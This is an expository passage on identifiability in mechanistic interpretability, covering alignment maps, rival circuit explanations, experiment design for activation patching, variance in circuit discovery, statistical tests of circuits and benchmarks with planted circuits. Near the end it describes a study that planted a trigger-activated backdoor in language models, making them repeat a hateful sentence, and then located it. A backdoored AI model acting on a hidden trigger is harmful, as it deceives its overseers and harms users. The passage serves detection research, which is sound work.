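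Another kind of ambiguity concerns which units we use to describe a layer. Suppose a layer has two numbers, h₁ = x and h₂ = y, and the output is h₁ + h₂. We can describe the layer as two components that each carry one input, which the next layer adds. We can also describe it by the sum s = h₁ + h₂ and the difference d = h₁ − h₂. In that description, s already equals the output, and d has no effect on it.

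Suppose x = 1 and y = 2, and a researcher changes h₁ to 5. In the first description, the output becomes 5 + 2 = 7. In the second, the same change raises s from 3 to 7 and d from −1 to 3, so the output is again 7. Every intervention in one description translates into an intervention in the other that predicts the same result, so no experiment on this layer can distinguish them, however many inputs the researcher tests.

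In this case, researchers could treat the two descriptions as one explanation. This becomes less reasonable when the translation is complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when researchers allow any reversible translation, which they call an alignment map. The map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, and the map then converts the result back into activations.

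Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, there is an alignment map between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that each layer has, for every possible output, an activation that produces it. The algorithm's steps must also fit into the network's layers in the right order.

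The earlier test on a network that adds three numbers, where a swap between two runs should give 12, suggests why. If the layer keeps all the information about its input, a flexible enough map can assign this pair of inputs an activation that makes the network output 12, and do the same for every other pair, like a lookup table. The test then succeeds even if the network never computes the proposed intermediate sum.

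This also happened in a small network that had to decide whether the items were equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both. The proposed intermediate steps were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones when the maps were linear, a class that includes the rotations researchers usually train. Flexible maps gave a nearly perfect match in every layer. A researcher using linear maps could therefore draw a conclusion about where the network held this information that flexible maps would not support.

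Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on the task with Mary and John, using an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This accuracy was measured on sentences outside the training set, so testing more sentences of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

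Accuracy was low on a harder test, in which the sentences used names that were absent from the training set. Measurement can therefore rule out some maps that have learned too much about particular inputs, but it cannot determine how complicated a map researchers should allow. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps tracked the largest model's progress during training more closely, so they leaned towards linear descriptions, but they could not justify this formally.

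The theorem makes results from linear maps conditional on an assumption about how the network stores information. It does not invalidate them, because it relies on much more flexible maps. *The Dead Salmons* similarly recommends asking richer questions when several mechanisms are each sufficient, and narrowing the class of explanations when many models fit the same data.

### Whether there is one true explanation

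A realist holds that a network carries out one computation and that researchers should try to find it. This view works well for the network with A and B, because both routes exist and a circuit with only one of them makes false predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a realist has even more reason to care about identifiability, since finding the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. Unless a nonlinear function singles out one pair, realism helps less in choosing whether to describe the layer by h₁ and h₂ or by their sum and difference, because the two descriptions agree about everything the layer does.

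Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits. This is a sensible response to the flexible maps, which can hide a whole computation inside the translation. But it does not distinguish A from B, and it favours either of them over the complete answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in its experiments, and it also questions whether researchers should reject an entirely different explanation merely because it has one more component.

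Pragmatists doubt that an explanation must be unique. They consider it good if it helps people predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe motion with different quantities but make the same predictions. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Wu and colleagues argued partly on pragmatic grounds when they defended swaps along trained directions against the charge of illusion.

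The pragmatic view is persuasive when the competing explanations agree on everything the user needs to know. The circuit with A alone is enough for predicting Y from X, but not for stopping the network from ever producing a 1, because the network would still produce it through B after the user disabled A. A report that either route might be enough would alert the user to check B as well, so *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

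## Designing and checking tracer experiments on neural networks

To report every explanation that fits, researchers need a list of candidates and experiments that could tell them apart. A flux-style analysis of a neural network would take six steps:

1. Fix the behaviour, the inputs, the components and the candidate paths, and decide how to measure the output.
2. Calculate what each candidate predicts for each possible intervention.
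3. Choose interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ.
4. Run the interventions and fit the unknown quantities.
5. Test the fit, partly on interventions that played no role in it.
6. Report every candidate that survives, with the uncertainty of its fitted values.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar workflow, but exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

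### Three routes with unknown weights

Suppose information can reach a network's output by three routes through four components, P, Q, R and S:

- Route 1 goes through P and then R.
- Route 2 goes through P and then S.
- Route 3 goes through Q and then R.

A researcher patches in activations from a second run. Patching a component marks every route that passes through it, and each marked route adds an unknown amount, its weight, to the output. The researcher patches P, then Q, then both together:

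| Patched | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| P and Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The last row is the sum of the other two, so the three interventions have rank 2. They show that route 3 has a weight of 2 and that the weights of routes 1 and 2 add up to 5. Weights of 4 and 1 fit, and so do 1 and 4. Even 7 and −2 fit, because a route in a network can lower the output.

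Comparing predictions in advance would have shown that the last experiment could not help, because patching P and Q together gives 7 whether the weights are (4, 1, 2) or (1, 4, 2). Patching R, which marks routes 1 and 3, gives 6 in the first case and 3 in the second. If this intervention replaces the last one, the rows are (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which have rank 3. If the measured effect is 6, route 1 has a weight of 6 − 2 = 4 and route 2 has a weight of 5 − 4 = 1. Biochemists compare predictions in the same way when they choose tracers.

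The choice also affects precision. A network gives the same result every time on the same inputs, but an average over a sample of prompts has a standard error. If each effect has an independent standard error of 0.10, the three weights have standard errors of 0.14, 0.17 and 0.10. Marking the routes in pairs, by patching P, then R, then Q and S together, lowers all three to 0.09. This is slightly better than marking each route alone, because each weight contributes to two measurements instead of one.

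### When the routes interact

These calculations assume that the effects add up, so researchers have to test additivity first. They can do this by patching P and Q together, though this cannot separate routes 1 and 2. Patching them separately gives effects of 5 and 2, so additivity predicts 7. A result of 9 would show that route 3 interacts with at least one of the others.

But a result of 7 does not rule out an interaction between routes 1 and 2, because patching P always marks both. Suppose route 1 alone adds 4, route 2 alone adds nothing, and the two together add 5. Patching P, Q, both, and R still gives 5, 2, 7 and 6. An additive model fits all four results but wrongly gives route 2 a weight of 1. Patching S, which marks only route 2, reveals the mistake because it has no effect, whereas the model predicts an effect of 1.

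Interactions also increase the number of interventions needed, because each unknown requires at least one. With n routes there are n weights and n(n − 1)/2 possible interactions between pairs. If every group of routes can have its own interaction, there are 2ⁿ − 1 unknowns:

| Routes | Additive | With pairs | With all interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |

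Three routes can be marked in seven ways, and fitting every interaction uses all seven, leaving none for testing the fit. With twenty routes, researchers have to assume that most interactions are negligible. That assumption can be wrong, just as a flux model can wrongly omit a reaction.

### Choosing the next intervention

In a large network, researchers would need software to choose the interventions. As future work, *The Dead Salmons* proposes a Bayesian approach in which the software keeps a probability for each candidate explanation and chooses the intervention expected to reduce the uncertainty most. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) also suggests research on inferring the graph of interactions between components from intervention data.

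*MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents that search for circuits, and penalizes them for each run of the network, which encourages experiments that need few runs. However, looking for one small circuit that reproduces the behaviour is different from looking for the intervention that best distinguishes two rival circuits.

### Estimating effects from a sample of prompts

Measuring the effect of every connection exactly takes about two runs per connection per prompt. For the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, that is about 65 million runs. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects with attribution patching, which uses gradients. A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs.

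Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, prove that this refinement can rank routes wrongly even when their effects add up. For example, suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches:

a = x², which adds a²

b = x, which adds 0.8b

The true effects are 1 and 0.8. The gradient for a is 2a, or 2x², which averages 0.67 over the steps. Multiplying this average by the total change in a, which is 1, gives an estimate of 0.67, so the method ranks the stronger branch below the weaker one. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step. With small enough steps, this gives 1 and 0.8.

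They tested the method by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts and finding a circuit from each. The circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as those from integrated gradients did, and often more.

Some of the variation comes from differences between prompts rather than from the estimation method. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, the variation often exceeded the average.

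They also measured how much this changes the resulting circuits in three language models. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from resampled versions of the same dataset overlapped by 56% on average, those from newly generated datasets by 79%, and those from paraphrased prompts by 80%. In some cases, analysis settings mattered even more. For one model and task, changing how the method combined effects and replaced activations left an overlap of only 9%.

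Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 resampled datasets. The average in their own experiments is well below 80%. A stable circuit could still be wrong, since a biased method can make the same mistake on every sample.

Wu and colleagues found that a prompt's wording can matter much more than these averages indicate. In GPT-2 small, prompts testing subject-verb agreement fell into two groups by sentence template, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 80% overlap for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task, and they averaged effects over many prompts before choosing a circuit, while Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt. If the model does use different routes for different templates, fitting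 one set of weights to all of them has the same problem as fitting one set of fluxes to two kinds of cell.

### Testing a proposed circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements for a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
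- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the original model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from an irrelevant path added at random.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were in transformers made with Tracr, a tool that converts a program into weights, so researchers know the circuit exactly. Both of these circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed two, and one for completing the documentation of computer code passed one. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, one for the sentences about Mary and John and one for choosing a later year, passed none.

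Despite these failures, both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing up to 90% of the network, which suggests they were not arbitrary. But both included unnecessary parts, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those in the other, with little loss.

A circuit passes when the test detects no significant violation, which is more likely with a small sample. Passing is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation.

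Removing a circuit can be a misleading test on its own. In one experiment, replacing all of GPT-2 small's activations with those from another input did less damage than replacing only the activations in the proposed circuit.

Later work includes similar checks. After its agents find a circuit, *MechRL* tests whether removing that circuit destroys the behaviour, whether a random circuit of the same size works as well, and how much of the published circuit the agents found.

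### Comparison with random networks

A method may also find an explanation in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons* proposes running the same analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 2 of 100 random copies match the trained network's score, p is 3/101, or 0.03. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 copies can meet the usual 5% threshold.

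The paper tried this on probes, which are simple models trained to read information from activations. In the language model BERT, probes could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in networks with random weights. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their random-weight counterparts.

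The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and can survive random processing. The comparison measures how much training the later layers has added. These experiments only read activations, but the same formula can also apply to a circuit's score under intervention.

Outperforming random networks is also a weak test of whether a circuit is complete. In the network where either A or B is enough to produce the output, a circuit with only A could easily outperform random networks and still be incomplete because it omits B.

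### Keeping some interventions back

Biochemists can choose between flux models by checking how well each one predicts the labels from a tracer they did not use for fitting. In the three-route network, researchers can similarly fit the weights to the effects of patching P, Q and R, then predict the effect of patching S. The additive model predicts an effect of 1. If the measured effect is 0, the model is wrong, even though it fitted the earlier data perfectly.

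Repeating the same interventions on new prompts tests whether the result holds for other inputs, but patching P still marks routes 1 and 2 together. A thorough check needs both new prompts and new interventions.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* how much the type of intervention can matter. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by replacing everything outside it and measuring how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then ran the circuits on separate prompts, using activations from other prompts as replacements, and measured how often each gave the right kind of answer, which for most tasks meant the full model's answer.

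On the task of choosing a later year, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the separate prompts in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements used for scoring also came from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, this rose to 53.4%, and the circuits with better scores were on average 26 percentage points less accurate than the ones they outscored. Among circuits found by four automated methods, the one with the better score did worse in 13 to 24% of pairs, even with replacements from other prompts.

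Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replacements, which change the inputs to the remaining components. They selected 100 pairs in which the wrong preference persisted and restored some of the original signals. This reversed the preference in 96 of them, which is good evidence for their explanation in those pairs.

However, their measure of the better circuit also depends on an intervention, since it uses activations from other prompts. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because a circuit can closely match the model's probabilities and still give a different top answer when two answers are nearly tied. But near-ties are unlikely to explain average gaps as large as 26 points.

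### Recovering a circuit that researchers already know

The most direct test of a method is whether it finds a known circuit. Tracr provides such circuits, but most of the weights and activations in its networks are zero, unlike in trained networks. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped activations inside the circuit and penalised the network if its output differed from that of the circuit's algorithm. They also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output.

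Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark that scores many methods on the same tasks, trained a similar network on the Mary and John task. Each method ranked the network's connections by importance. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5:

| Method | Recovery score |
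|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of one connection at a time | 0.28 |

A score of 0.81 is clearly better than guessing, but it does not mean that 81% of the chosen connections are correct. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, of which 50 belong to the circuit. A method with a score of 0.8 might select 80% of the circuit's connections and 20% of the others, which gives 40 correct connections and 190 wrong ones.

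The poor result for exact patching is surprising, because the method measures each effect instead of estimating it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because they used fewer examples, as the method is slow, and because the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many at once. If the second reason is right, measuring single connections more accurately would not solve the problem.

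Exact patching did much better on *MIB*'s other measure, which tests how closely circuits of several sizes reproduce a trained model's preference between two answers. For GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, the distance between its circuits and the full model was 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. A method's success on one measure therefore does not guarantee success on the other. However, the two scores come from different networks, so they do not prove that a circuit can reproduce behaviour well and still be wrong.

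The improvements from a shared competition in 2025 were mostly in this second kind of score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes entries that combined several methods or discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples. Another entry, which scored whole paths instead of single connections, had a distance of 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.57 for a Qwen model on the same task. The paper gives no known-circuit recovery scores for the new entries.

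*CircuitKIT* (2026) compared six automated algorithms with the published Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small. The algorithms found between 0 and 67% of its attention heads. The one that found none still produced a circuit that fully preserved the behaviour when the rest of the network was set to zero. It may have found another sufficient route, or a circuit that works only under that intervention. The published circuit is also an imperfect reference, since it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests.

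### Why planted circuits may be easier

Gupta and colleagues warn that their networks are very small and that each performs only one task. They regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on a large language model. Success on them is weaker evidence about how a method will perform on large models.

The training makes the circuits easier to find. It penalises any influence from outside the circuit, so it discourages the backup heads and parallel routes that occur in ordinary networks. Researchers also choose the units in advance, whereas in an ordinary network they have to find them.

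Even when researchers plant a circuit in a network, the components that appear to matter can depend on the test. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks with swapped activations, then tested them by replacing activations with averages or zeros. Only components in the circuit affected the output when replaced with averages, but components outside it also did when replaced with zeros. This may be a fault of replacing activations with zeros, or the networks may not completely follow the planted circuits.

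Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, made the test more realistic by planting a behaviour in language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They added small trainable modules to each model and taught it to repeat a hateful sentence whenever a prompt contained a trigger. Training examples of this behaviour could change only a designated set of units in the modules, so they knew where the behaviour had to be.

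The method ranked units using one set of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on another. A circuit passed if it produced the behaviour almost as often as the full set of units did, and if removing it eliminated the behaviour on every test prompt. The circuits that passed lay mostly inside the designated set, with far more overlap than chance would predict.

This is encouraging evidence that behaviour added by this kind of training can be found. But the designated set shows only where the circuit should be, not which of the set's units are necessary. The behaviour was also unusually distinct, and the modules were designed so that only a few units would be active at once. A behaviour learned during ordinary training might be spread across the whole model and share components with many other behaviours.

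A harder benchmark would plant two routes that can each produce the behaviour alone, then check whether a method reports both.
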